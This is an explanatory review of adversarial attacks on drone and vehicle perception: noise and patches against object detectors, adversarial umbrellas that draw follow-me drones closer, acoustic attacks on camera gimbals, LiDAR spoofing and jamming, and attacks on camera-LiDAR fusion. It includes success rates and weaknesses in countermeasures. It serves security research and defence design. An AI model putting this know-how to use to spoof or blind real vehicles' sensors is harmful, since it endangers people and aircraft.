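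Results for detectors fit this expectation. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked detection transformers, a newer type of detector that uses a mechanism called attention to compare parts of the picture with each other. Their noise, limited to 8/255, disrupts that mechanism and cut the mean average precision of one model, DETR, from 0.421 to 0.010. Random noise of the same size left it at 0.399. The noise made for DETR also lowered the score of a version of DINO, a related model, from 0.492 to 0.122, while noise made for DINO itself lowered it to 0.042.

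Attacks that earlier researchers calculated on substitute models were even weaker, despite using twice the noise. Most left DETR with a score between 0.127 and 0.286, though one that ran for more than 3,000 steps reduced it to 0.06. A larger version of DINO, which scores 0.568 on unaltered pictures, scored between 0.423 and 0.507 under the substitute attacks.

Changing the camera can weaken an attack even more. The best infrared pattern from van Lier and colleagues reduced precision by 97 per cent on daytime infrared video, but by only 39 per cent on night-time infrared and 29 per cent on visible-light video. A pattern made for visible light reduced precision by 7 per cent on daytime infrared and 2 per cent on night-time infrared. Each kind of video had its own detector, so these figures reflect a change of model as well as camera.

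### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

The stop-sign study that Yeke and colleagues cite was an early attempt to make a pattern work from many viewpoints. Eykholt and colleagues calculated the pattern from pictures of stop signs taken under various conditions. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they tried both a full-size printed sign to lay over the real one, with changes allowed anywhere on it, and stickers that changed only a few areas. In the laboratory, the classifier read a sign with stickers as "Speed Limit 45". The study's high success rates apply to this classifier, which had to name the sign but did not have to find it in the scene.

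In the same month, July 2017, a rival study by Lu, Sibai and colleagues, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, reported that the physical attacks available then did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They suggested that each pattern works over a narrow range of distances, so an approaching car would misread the sign only briefly. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reached the conclusion in its title using data that Eykholt and colleagues had shared.

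By December, researchers from the July study had found attacks that fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, over whole video sequences and with physical objects (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). They had expected this to be difficult because a detector has to place its own bounding box, and its imprecise placement tends to disrupt the adversarial pattern. The attacks needed large perturbations.

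Tracking also hinders attacks, because an attack must mislead the detector in enough successive frames to affect the track. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) describes tests on self-driving systems in which tracking made attacks harder, but carefully designed ones still succeeded.

The stop-sign study only weakly supports what Yeke and colleagues inferred from it, because it attacked a classifier and a visual check needs a detector. Later work provides much stronger support for their broader claim that an attacker can mislead a vision model.

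### Detectors in 2026

Newer and larger detectors are still vulnerable. Jayasundara and colleagues attacked eight detection transformers with full access to each, and none kept a mean average precision above 0.12. The largest, which has more than a billion weights, fell from 0.621 to 0.116.

Liang and colleagues tested patches on eleven current models. These were ordinary detectors with a fixed list of classes, open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a written phrase describes, and small vision-language models, which answer a written request with the coordinates of a box. For each model, they calculated one patch and placed it digitally on a person's chest or middle, usually making it half as wide as the person. Even a plain patch can make a model miss a person by covering part of them, so they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a grey square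 of the same size.

They tested the patches on pictures similar to those used to make them, and on previously unused street scenes taken from a car. The table gives the share of people the models failed to locate and the share for whom the models returned no box at all.

| Model | Similar pictures: failures | No box | Street scenes: failures | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26s (fixed classes) | 65% | 62% | 39% | 31% |
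| RT-DETRv2 (fixed classes) | 62% | 54% | 80% | 61% |
| YOLO-World (open vocabulary) | 18% | 16% | 25% | 22% |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny (open vocabulary) | 64% | 49% | 62% | 9% |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 58% | 57% | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (vision-language) | 9% | 1% | 10% | 0% |

Resistance varies widely within each type, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model would not reliably help. MiniCPM resisted best, but without a patch it found only 51 per cent of the people in the street scenes, and its low failure rate there is based only on those people.

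When a model failed but still returned a box, the box was in the wrong place. Sometimes it enclosed the patch instead of the person. If the patch is half as wide as the person, a system that estimates distance from the box's width would place the person at twice their actual distance.

Liang and colleagues consider a wrong box more dangerous than a missing one, because later stages of the system can detect that a box is missing. This would not always be true in open sky, where having no box is normal. There, the system can detect that a box is missing only if it has other evidence of a drone, such as a position report.

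These experiments used people, and the researchers did not print the patches or photograph them. A person close to a camera fills enough pixels for a detailed pattern to be visible. A patch half as wide as the 7-pixel drone in the earlier example would be three or four pixels across.

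## Do these attacks work on real cameras in flight?

Some of these attacks work at close range. A patterned umbrella made small commercial drones fly into the person they were following, and sound made a drone's camera switch to the wrong target. But those drones were tracking people on the ground, and a camera captures far less detail of another drone 50 metres away. The results also depend on whether the attacker can access the image data, can only put an object in view, or has to disturb the camera from a distance.

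### Access to the image data

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani studied how an attack on the image data would affect two small quadrotors flying together indoors. They inserted the errors that a successful attack would cause into the output of one drone's detector, without calculating any perturbations. Their 16 experiments therefore measure the consequences of a successful attack but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

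The drones had to keep a fixed spacing of 0.9 metres, but neither used its camera to detect the other. Each drone detected a small ground vehicle instead, estimated its own position relative to that vehicle from the detector's bounding box, and sent the position to the other drone over Wi-Fi. A Kalman filter combined the camera's estimates with velocity data from a motion-capture system, which replaced onboard sensors. Each experiment ran for 1,000 steps, or about 35 seconds.

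In some experiments, the detector labelled the ground vehicle as an aeroplane, so the filter received no new position and had to rely on the velocity alone. In others, the researchers added ten false boxes around the vehicle, each with a confidence 10 per cent higher than the real box's. The filter had a gate that accepted only boxes close to the vehicle's predicted position. The table shows selected results, and its last column sums the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty over the whole experiment.

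| Inserted error | Typical departure from intended spacing | Filter's total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 m | 41 |
| 80% of detections missing | 0.10 m | 232 |
| 95% of detections missing | 0.62 m | 1,985 |
| False boxes, altered by 15% | 0.12 m | 40 |
| False boxes, altered by 45% | 0.25 m | 46 |
| False boxes, altered by 75% | 0.21 m | 46 |

Accurate velocity data helped the drones cope with missing detections until nearly all detections were missing. Uncertainty rose faster when the misses came in longer runs. With 80 per cent of detections missing, total uncertainty was then 586 instead of 232. A visual check should not tolerate missing detections in the same way, because a filter that continues a track without them produces a position but no new evidence that the neighbour is there.

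False boxes quadrupled the drones' departure from their intended spacing in the worst case, but hardly changed the filter's uncertainty. A drone could therefore tell from its own filter that detections were missing, but not that detections were in the wrong place. Altering the boxes by 75 per cent did slightly less harm than altering them by 45 per cent, perhaps because the gate rejected the most distorted ones. When the boxes were altered by 30 per cent, the filter began to follow the wrong ones after about 11 seconds, and the drones drifted out of formation. The extra boxes also lengthened the average step from 35 to 41 milliseconds and the slowest from 109 to 141.

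These experiments also show that wrong camera data can make an honest drone send false reports. The affected drone sent its neighbour a wrong position even though nobody had forged its messages. A drone that navigates by camera to avoid relying on GNSS could do the same.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

The attackers that Yeke and colleagues consider can't alter another drone's image data, so they would have to put something in front of its camera. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026) did this to drones that automatically follow a person. The user marks the person in the first image, and a tracker draws a box around the same person in each later one. The drone keeps its distance by flying forward when the box shrinks and backward when it grows.

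Researchers printed adversarial patterns on umbrellas to attack drones that follow a person. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the tracker draws its box around a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The drone responds as if the person had moved away, and flies closer.

Suppose the drone starts at a distance d₀. Let λ be the umbrella's width divided by the person's, and r the width of the box divided by the width of the umbrella in the picture. The drone stops when the box is back to its original size, which happens at a distance of

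d = λ · r · d₀.

If the umbrella is as wide as the person and the box is half as wide as the umbrella, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 6 metres. The box has to cover a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella as the drone approaches to draw it closer than that. Xie and colleagues therefore calculated some patterns over a series of simulated distances, which produced nested designs whose finer details take effect at close range.

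The researchers ran white-box and black-box tests of the umbrellas. For the white-box tests, they built their own following drone and made patterns for four trackers whose weights they had. For safety, an operator carried this drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the tracker's bounding box returned to its original size. For the black-box tests, they flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the trackers inside.

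| Test | Came within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own drone, carried, simple patterns | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |
| Own drone, carried, nested patterns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, flown from 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo, flown from about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1, flown from about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Nine metres is the range of a net gun, which the researchers used to capture the DJI Mini 4 Pro in one demonstration. They counted half a metre as a crash. The 100 per cent in the first column is less impressive because some of the carried tests began within 9 metres. The last column is more informative, since only the nested patterns brought the carried drone to within half a metre. The carried tests also used the same person and place as the videos the researchers had used to calculate the patterns.

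Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It had a simple pattern, made for a tracker called MixFormer, that looks rather like a standing person. Xie and colleagues think this resemblance helped it work on unfamiliar trackers. If so, the umbrella may have worked partly because it looked like a smaller person, and finding out how much the calculated pattern adds would require flights with an ordinary photograph. In the researchers' digital tests, photographs of people scored 36 per cent on average, compared with 34 per cent for the simple patterns and 54 per cent for the nested patterns. When both the person and the place were new, the photographs scored 13 per cent and the nested patterns scored 34 per cent.

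The two smaller drones were also easier to crash because they normally follow from only 2 metres away. Xie and colleagues suspect that these drones lack some of the checks the DJI Mini 4 Pro runs on the tracker's output.

For detect-and-avoid, the distance error is the important part of this result, because a shrunken box around a neighbouring drone could make a report that placed it too far away look correct. But this attack used an umbrella, which is much larger than most small drones, and its holder can keep it pointed at the camera.

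### Printed patches seen from above

Several studies have put patches on cars to try to hide the cars from an overhead camera. These studies used distances more typical of those between drones than the umbrella tests did, and the attacks were much weaker.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test with real cars. The researchers filmed printed patches from a drone at 60 metres and from a building at 40 metres. They had full access to the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead pictures. One kind of patch, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, lay on the car's roof. The other was three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car.

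In digital tests on pictures of a street, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 81 per cent and the roof patch reduced it by 71 per cent. When the researchers filmed printed versions on the same street, the roof patches worked better, reducing confidence by 66 to 80 per cent. The strips reduced it by 57 per cent for one car and 25 per cent for another.

The drone filmed three cars with adversarial patches on their roofs in a car park, and detection confidence fell by 25, 49 and 79 per cent. In digital tests on the same car park, patches with random patterns reduced confidence by 51 per cent, more than two of the three printed patches did. The researchers didn't print any random patches for comparison, so part of the measured effect may come simply from covering the roof.

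Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests with the same kinds of patch. Their paper takes its physical results from Du and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm them. They suggest that the reversal occurs because a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground work only if they line up with the car, and small placement errors spoil the effect.

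Woo and Lee also tried to make patches more robust by calculating them on pictures with simulated snow, rain and fog. They concluded that this did not help, because roof patches made this way reduced the detector's confidence by 54 per cent instead of 73. But the same patches did better by another measure, lowering the detector's mean average precision from 0.562 without a patch to 0.041, compared with 0.060 for patches made without simulated weather.

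Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared each calculated decal with an ordinary design of the same size, a comparison the real-car test lacked. In simulated aerial pictures, the calculated decals made four detectors miss 3 to 7 per cent of the vehicles they had found without a decal. The ordinary designs made them miss 1 to 5 per cent. The calculated pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points.

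The decals did better against segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture instead of drawing boxes, but the effect still faded quickly with height. When the camera looked almost straight down, the decal succeeded against one model, to which the researchers had full access, in 69 per cent of views from 19 to 30 metres and in 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

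Low resolution explains part of the loss. When each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of the scene, a 2-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide. The design has 256 points along each side, so about seven of them blur into one pixel in each direction. The effect of colour was mixed. The researchers measured which colours their printer could reproduce and found them 46 per cent less vivid than the usual digital set. Limiting the design to those colours strengthened the attack on three of six segmentation models but weakened it on two of the four detectors.

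Attacks lose more of their effectiveness when the attacker doesn't know the picture in advance. When Shrestha and colleagues calculated a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 succeeded. A single decal designed to work on all vehicles and from many viewpoints succeeded in only 42 per cent of the same pictures. An attacker who prints a pattern before a flight has to use this more general kind, because the distance, angle and background will be different in the next encounter.

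The researchers then printed decals, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances equivalent to heights of 21 to 49 metres. None of the 21 attempts fooled the detector. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3 per cent.

In simulation, the attack succeeded in 12.1 per cent of views from nearly overhead, so the test is too small to show that printing weakened it. Another decal succeeded, but at a shorter distance than any simulated. Shrestha and colleagues also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who tested printed patches and concluded that the threat to overhead detectors may be lower than earlier work had suggested.

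### Disturbing the camera with sound or light

Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. The gimbal relies on motion sensors, and certain sounds can make these sensors register movement that isn't happening. The motors then correct for the false movement and swing the camera away from where it should point.

Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, used this weakness against drones that follow people. Their attack, Banshee, predicts where people will appear in the drone's picture, then swings the camera so that a second person appears where the tracker expects the first. The drone then follows the wrong person. Even if this fails, the tracker may lose its target. The attacker has to study an identical gimbal beforehand and observe the drone and the people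 during the attack, but doesn't need access to the drone's software.

In simulation, the attack made the tracker switch targets in 80.6 per cent of trials and lose the target in another 15.5 per cent, a total of 96.1 per cent, although the abstract of the same work gives 98.3 per cent. Li and colleagues report success in 95.5 per cent of real-world trials on a commercial drone, some on a bench and some in flight. Their set-ups included a distant speaker and a device attached to the gimbal. The poster does not give the speaker's range or separate success rates for the speaker and the attached device, so the overall rate can't be taken as the success rate for an attacker on the ground.

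Banshee matters here because a visual check needs to know where the camera is pointing. In the earlier example, turning the camera by 5.7 degrees shifts a neighbouring drone 50 metres away by about 100 pixels in the image, as much as a 5-metre sideways error in its reported position. If the software took the camera's direction from the same disturbed sensor, the error in direction could cancel out the error in reported position. The background would also shift, which might reveal the attack, and Li and colleagues did not try to hold the camera at a steady false angle. It would be simpler for an attacker to turn the camera until the neighbour is out of view. Banshee works by disturbing the gimbal, so it does not apply to a camera fixed to the drone's body.

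Light can interfere with drones that use two cameras to avoid obstacles. An object appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and software calculates its distance from that difference:

distance = f · b/s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the spacing between the cameras and s the difference in pixels. With f = 1,000 and cameras 10 centimetres apart, an object 5 metres away gives a difference of 20 pixels. An attacker who shines light into both cameras can create bright spots that the software matches as if they were one object. It then calculates a distance to an obstacle that doesn't exist.

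Zhou and colleagues studied this weakness in drones' collision avoidance. Xie and colleagues report that this kind of attack, which they call DoubleStar, has a range of about 6 metres. Two drones closing at 30 metres per second cover that distance in a fifth of a second, so the attack would hardly matter in a fast encounter. It could matter more to a drone hovering near people or moving slowly in a group.

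Even without an attacker, two closely spaced cameras would be little use for checking distant drones. In this example, the position of an object 50 metres away differs by only 2 pixels between the two images, so a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance to 33 or 100 metres.

### Nearby people and distant drones

None of these experiments attacked a detector that was looking for another aircraft in flight. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani trained their detector to recognise drones, but they inserted errors only into its detections of the ground vehicle. In the patch studies, the cameras pointed down at cars. FlyTrap and Banshee attacked trackers that started with a target already marked, whereas a detect-and-avoid system has to find the other aircraft first.

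With the 1,000-pixel camera used in earlier examples, an umbrella 1 metre wide is 83 pixels across at 12 metres, while the 0.35-metre drone from those examples is 7 pixels wide at 50 metres. The drone would be about 2 pixels tall, so even a pattern covering its entire side would have only 14 pixels. It would have to come within 10 metres to look as wide as the 36-pixel decal, which barely affected detectors. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, it would cover that remaining distance in a third of a second.

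A printed pattern is therefore unlikely to be the main threat to a visual check in a fast encounter between small drones. It has a better chance of working on larger aircraft. The six-rotor drone that ViSafe had to avoid has a frontal diagonal of about 1.8 metres and would span 36 pixels at almost 50 metres. A pattern also has more time to work in slow-moving groups.

But small drones are also harder to detect. A drone that covers 14 pixels may be close to the limit of what the detector can find. An attacker might hide it without computing an adversarial pattern, by painting it to match the sky or approaching from below the horizon, where ViSafe often failed even without an attack. The weak results for printed patches therefore don't prove that a camera would reliably notice a hostile drone.

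A direct test would fly the same drone past another drone's camera in three finishes: a calculated pattern, an ordinary pattern in the same colours, and plain paint. Counting detections at each distance would give the drop in detection probability that a visual check has to allow for. The test needs the ordinary pattern because, in the tests by Shrestha and colleagues, it accounted for much of the apparent success against detectors.

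## Does adding LiDAR close the gap?

Adding LiDAR would make a visual check harder to fool, but not impossible. LiDAR measures distance much better than a single camera, and noise in an image has no effect on it. But an attacker can shine laser light into the sensor to add or erase points. Researchers have made a pedestrian disappear from the LiDAR data of a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. The main experiments all used cars or other ground vehicles, so it's uncertain how well these attacks would work against a drone in flight.

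### Why image noise does not carry over

A LiDAR measures distance by timing its own light pulses. A pattern printed on a drone may change how strongly the surface reflects a pulse, but not how long the light takes to return. A drone whose pattern fools a camera's detector therefore still appears at the right distance in the point cloud.

Paint can still matter in a simpler way, because a dark surface may reflect too little light for the sensor to detect. Nonaka and Matsuno's team at Keio University measured this with a prototype sensor (*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, 2026). Its range was 120 metres for a surface that reflects 90 per cent of the laser light, but only about 50 metres for one that reflects 10 per cent.

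### False echoes

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a basic LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echo from another source's pulse at the same wavelength, because both arrive through the same channel and the sensor accepts either. If a false pulse arrives before the true echo and the sensor registers it instead, the measured point appears closer than it is.

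An attacker has to know when the sensor will fire in each direction to add an object with a chosen shape. Erasing an object takes less knowledge, because the attacker can flood the receiver with rapid pulses that mask the true echoes and scatter the points to random distances. The points no longer resemble an object, so the detector doesn't mark one.

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) reports that researchers on self-driving cars consider hiding a real object more dangerous than adding a ghost, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. Both attacks matter to a position check, since false points at a claimed position could confirm a ghost, and erasing an honest drone's points could lead the receiver to reject a true report.

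A ghost would also need false LiDAR points that follow its reported path from scan to scan. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of more than 460,000 point clouds for testing driving software, simulates ghosts that keep pace with the car or stay in one place. Neither kind has to match a stream of position messages.

### Older sensors and the first countermeasures

In an early attack in 2015, researchers recorded a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back, but this could not create a fake object closer than the attacker's device or in a different direction from it. Later attacks controlled individual points, at first about 10, then 60, then 200.

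Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, raised the number of fake points to more than 6,000, enough to imitate a whole car. They tested nine LiDAR models from up to 10 metres away. They could choose the shape of the fake object on only one, the older Velodyne VLP-16.

Newer sensors resisted attacks better because of two features that manufacturers had added to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies when the sensor fires. With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor sends two pulses in quick succession, varies the interval between them, and accepts only echoes with the same interval.

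Timing randomisation scatters false points in distance by an amount that depends on the sensor. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that false points on one model landed anywhere up to 45 metres nearer or farther than intended, while the typical error on another was only 1.5 metres. If a position check accepted any return within 9 metres of the claimed distance, about one in five false points would pass on the first sensor and nearly all would pass on the second. The first sensor's false points would also jump back and forth between scans, which a tracker could detect.

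The success of a ghost-car attack also depends on the detector. The researchers tested five versions of one detector design, each trained on a different set of driving data, against simulated ghost cars with various amounts of timing randomisation. The average success rate ranged from 10 per cent for one version to 100 per cent for another. The two versions that most readily detected ghost cars could recognise a car from as few as ten points. That sensitivity also made them harder to blind, since they could still find a car after an attack had erased most of its points. A detector for small, distant drones would have to be even more sensitive, because it would often have fewer than ten points.

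Removal attacks worked on some newer sensors too. In an outdoor test, flooding the receiver hid five real cars from the detector for over 10 seconds. The researchers then simulated a car approaching a stationary one at 40 kilometres per hour. With three of the four LiDARs, the car crashed in all ten trials if the attack began 18 metres or more away. With the fourth, which used pulse fingerprinting, the attack could fool a detector up to 32 per cent of the time, but the car never crashed, probably because the tracker bridged the gaps between detections.

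### Attacks at driving speed

The 2025 experiments weakened the case for relying on fingerprinting. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues concentrated the false pulses on the part of each scan that covered the object they wanted to hide. A dense enough stream of pulses contains, by chance, some pairs with an interval the LiDAR accepts. In a stationary outdoor test, the attack hid a real car from a LiDAR with fingerprinting in 98 per cent of frames over 15 seconds.

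They then tried to hide a pedestrian from a LiDAR on the roof of an approaching car. The attack began about 110 metres from the car. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian with the car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, and how often it missed the same pedestrian without the attack.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Randomised timing: attack | No attack | Fingerprinting: attack | No attack |
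|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

The sensor with randomised timing gave almost no protection at distances down to 20 metres, roughly the braking distance at that speed. With fingerprinting, the attack still made a large difference beyond 30 metres. Within 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50 per cent figure is not evidence that the attack worked at that range.

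The researchers also attacked a car with an older LiDAR, driven by the open-source software Autoware. At 5 kilometres per hour, the car hit an inflatable mock car that the attack had hidden. At 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for a ghost wall. They did not run the high-speed tests with the software in control, so the low-speed crash is the only collision they demonstrated.

Aiming at a drone would be harder because a drone climbs, descends and tilts. The road was straight and flat and the attackers knew the LiDAR's height, so their device only had to turn from side to side. At 100 metres, an aiming error of 1 degree misses by about 1.7 metres.

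Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think software could recognise a removal attack from the randomised points it leaves behind. A drone that notices such an attack should stop counting missing LiDAR returns as evidence against its neighbours' reports. It would then be no better protected than a camera-only drone, but the attack wouldn't make it reject true reports.

### New defences in 2026

Two newer defences, both developed partly by researchers who had worked on the attacks, try to recover the true echoes. Nonaka and colleagues varied the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval between them, so a false pair has to match both. During an attack on a scene with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the defence raised the share of correct measurements from zero to 73 per cent.

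That is enough to make a pedestrian visible again, but a small drone has fewer points to lose. If a drone returned exactly one point per scan, and that point had a 73 per cent chance of surviving, the LiDAR would miss the drone in 27 per cent of scans. If the losses were independent, three scans would still contain at least one true point 98 per cent of the time. The researchers have not yet shown that the prototype can do this in real time, because they scanned an indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards.

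The other defence uses the full record of the light that reaches each receiver. A LiDAR normally discards most of this record after finding the strongest peak. Many LiDARs take several measurements at once. An attacker's wide beam produces the same pattern in all the receivers, while true echoes differ according to what each laser hits. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find and remove the attack pulses. On a real LiDAR, it recovered 92 per cent of the hidden vehicles when the sensor was stationary and 73 per cent while driving. A drone returns fewer points than a vehicle, so these rates may be too optimistic for drones.

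Controlling the shape of a ghost is still difficult on new sensors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) introduces a stronger way to inject false points but acknowledges that the method may have limited effect on LiDARs with randomised timing or pulse fingerprints. The attack targets a robot's estimate of its own position, which some robots obtain by matching LiDAR scans to a map. An earlier version, *SLAMSpoof* (2025), misled a real robot in this way on a long journey. A drone that used LiDAR to replace GNSS would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack and, if misled, would look for its neighbours in the wrong places.

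### Shaped objects and mirrors

An attacker can also change the object that the laser pulses hit, without interfering with the pulses themselves. A program searches for a shape whose LiDAR points cause the model to give a wrong answer, much as it would search for the colours of an adversarial patch. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes one such object, which hides a vehicle when placed on its roof.

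*LiDAttack* (2024) reports tests with printed objects, their shapes calculated to mislead the detector, placed next to real ones, including a bicycle outdoors. In the indoor tests, ordinary objects in the same position did not mislead the detector, so the calculated shape caused the errors. The attack was less successful at shorter distances, where the target returned more points and was easier to recognise.

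A mirror can hide an object from LiDAR without any calculation, because it reflects the laser pulses elsewhere. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a flat 60 by 40 centimetre mirror hid a traffic cone 4 metres in front of a stationary vehicle. Researchers are already developing defences against mirrors, including *MirrorGuard* (2026).

Calculated shapes are unlikely to be much use on a small drone far away, because the LiDAR receives too few points to capture a shape. In the earlier example, it received about one point per scan from a drone 35 centimetres wide at 50 metres. Deflecting the pulse would still work, since a mirrored surface at the right angle could send it into empty sky and the receiver would record nothing.

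### Deceiving the camera and LiDAR together

Combining camera and LiDAR data, known as sensor fusion, should expose an attack on only one of the sensors. Some systems run a separate detector on each sensor's data and compare the results. Others feed both kinds of data into one network, which learns how much weight to give each.

One object can deceive both sensors because its shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed traffic cone designed to do this. On a miniature road, the researchers placed an ordinary cone and the adversarial one at the same 20 positions, at a distance equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres on a full-size road. The system detected the ordinary cone at 19 positions and the adversarial one at only 2. With another LiDAR model that they had not designed the cone for, the attack still succeeded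 at 17 of the 20 positions.

An attacker can sometimes fool a system that combines cameras and LiDAR by attacking only one of the sensors. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) hid a car from a fusion network by adding a few LiDAR points above it, without changing the camera image. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on the camera alone. If a single network combines the data before detecting objects, an error from one sensor can outweigh correct data from the other.

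The frustum attack is the most relevant to a false position report. A box in a camera image corresponds to a frustum in the space behind it, a pyramid with its tip cut off that widens with distance. False LiDAR points anywhere in this frustum are consistent with the camera image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) introduced the attack, demonstrated it physically, and tested it on eight perception algorithms in more than 75 million scenarios.

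In the earlier example, a drone 50 metres away reports a position 5 metres farther away than it really is. A LiDAR would normally expose this error, but a camera can hardly detect it. If an attacker also shifts the LiDAR return 5 metres back, the readings from both sensors are consistent with the false report, and the camera adds almost no protection. Nobody appears to have combined a frustum attack with a false position report.

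### Should both sensors have to agree?

Suppose a camera misses a real drone in 20 per cent of frames and a LiDAR misses it in 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, both miss it in 2 per cent of frames (0.2 × 0.1). But fog or a tree can affect both sensors at once. If the camera fails every time the LiDAR does, both miss the drone in 10 per cent of frames.

A designer also has to decide whether the check should accept a report when either sensor detects something at the claimed position, or only when both do. Suppose each sensor also detects something at an empty position in 1 per cent of frames, perhaps because of a bird. The table compares the two rules, assuming the sensors fail independently and the attacker fully controls the LiDAR's output at the claimed position.

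| | Either sensor is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real drone confirmed, no attack | 98% | 72% |
| Empty position confirmed, no attack | 2% | 0.01% |
| Empty position confirmed, attacker adds LiDAR points | 100% | 1% |
| Real drone confirmed, attacker erases LiDAR points | 80% | 0% |

If a drone accepts confirmation from either sensor, an attacker can get a ghost confirmed by deceiving just one. Requiring confirmation from both protects against ghosts but lets an attacker block the confirmation of an honest drone. Neither rule is best against both attacks, so a drone would do better to treat disagreement between the sensors as a separate result. It could then keep clear of the reported position without assuming the report is correct.

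Assuming that the sensors fail independently also makes a missing detection seem more informative than it is. If belief in a report starts at 0.95 and neither sensor detects the drone, belief falls to 0.28 under independence. It should fall only to 0.66 if both sensors can fail for the same reason, as in the worst case above. Software that assumed independence would therefore reject some honest reports too quickly in fog.

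### From a fooled sensor to a collision

A successful attack on a detector does not always harm the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers to trace how errors pass from the sensors to the vehicle's movements. They do not give an overall rate at which successful attacks harm the vehicle, and the published experiments could hardly support one. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning they list, researchers had tested only four against a system that combined several sensors.

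The review gives several reasons why an attack may not affect the vehicle. As with attacks on cameras, a tracker can compensate for brief errors. Errors far from the vehicle may not cause a sudden manoeuvre, but creating a ghost within 5 metres is difficult because the attacker must imitate the dense set of points that a nearby object returns. Complete driving systems also have safeguards that simplified research versions lack.

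Later stages can also make an error worse. A ghost at medium distance may seem harmless until the software predicts that it will move into the car's path. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this a more practical way to cause hard braking than placing a ghost directly in front of the car.

Confirming a false report could be easier than causing a crash. In the belief update described earlier, one detection at the claimed position nearly cancelled three misses. A check that gives a single LiDAR return this much weight would be vulnerable to an attack lasting one frame. If the check required returns that follow the reported path over several scans, the attacker would have to succeed repeatedly.

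### What changes on a drone

Almost all the LiDAR attacks covered by *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) targeted outdoor autonomous vehicles. In one of them, the attacker uses drones hovering near an obstacle to mislead the vehicle's LiDAR. The later experiments described here also kept the LiDAR on the ground, and included a moving car and a travelling robot but no drone in flight.

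Distance and movement would make a drone's LiDAR harder to hit, but the attacker would have fewer points to remove. In the driving tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, the attack apparently had to remove at least 95 per cent of a pedestrian's points before the detector failed completely. Erasing a single point may be enough to hide a small, distant drone.

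## Does fooling the image model defeat the position check?

Many false reports would pass the check even if the image model worked perfectly. Others would pass only if the detector saw a drone in empty sky, and making it do that is much harder than making it miss a real one. Yeke and colleagues suggested that adversarial noise could help their attacks evade a visual check, but did not specify what the noise would have to do. Without a direct test, the answer for each kind of report has to be inferred from the geometry of the check and from attacks on vision alone.

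### What the camera would have to get wrong

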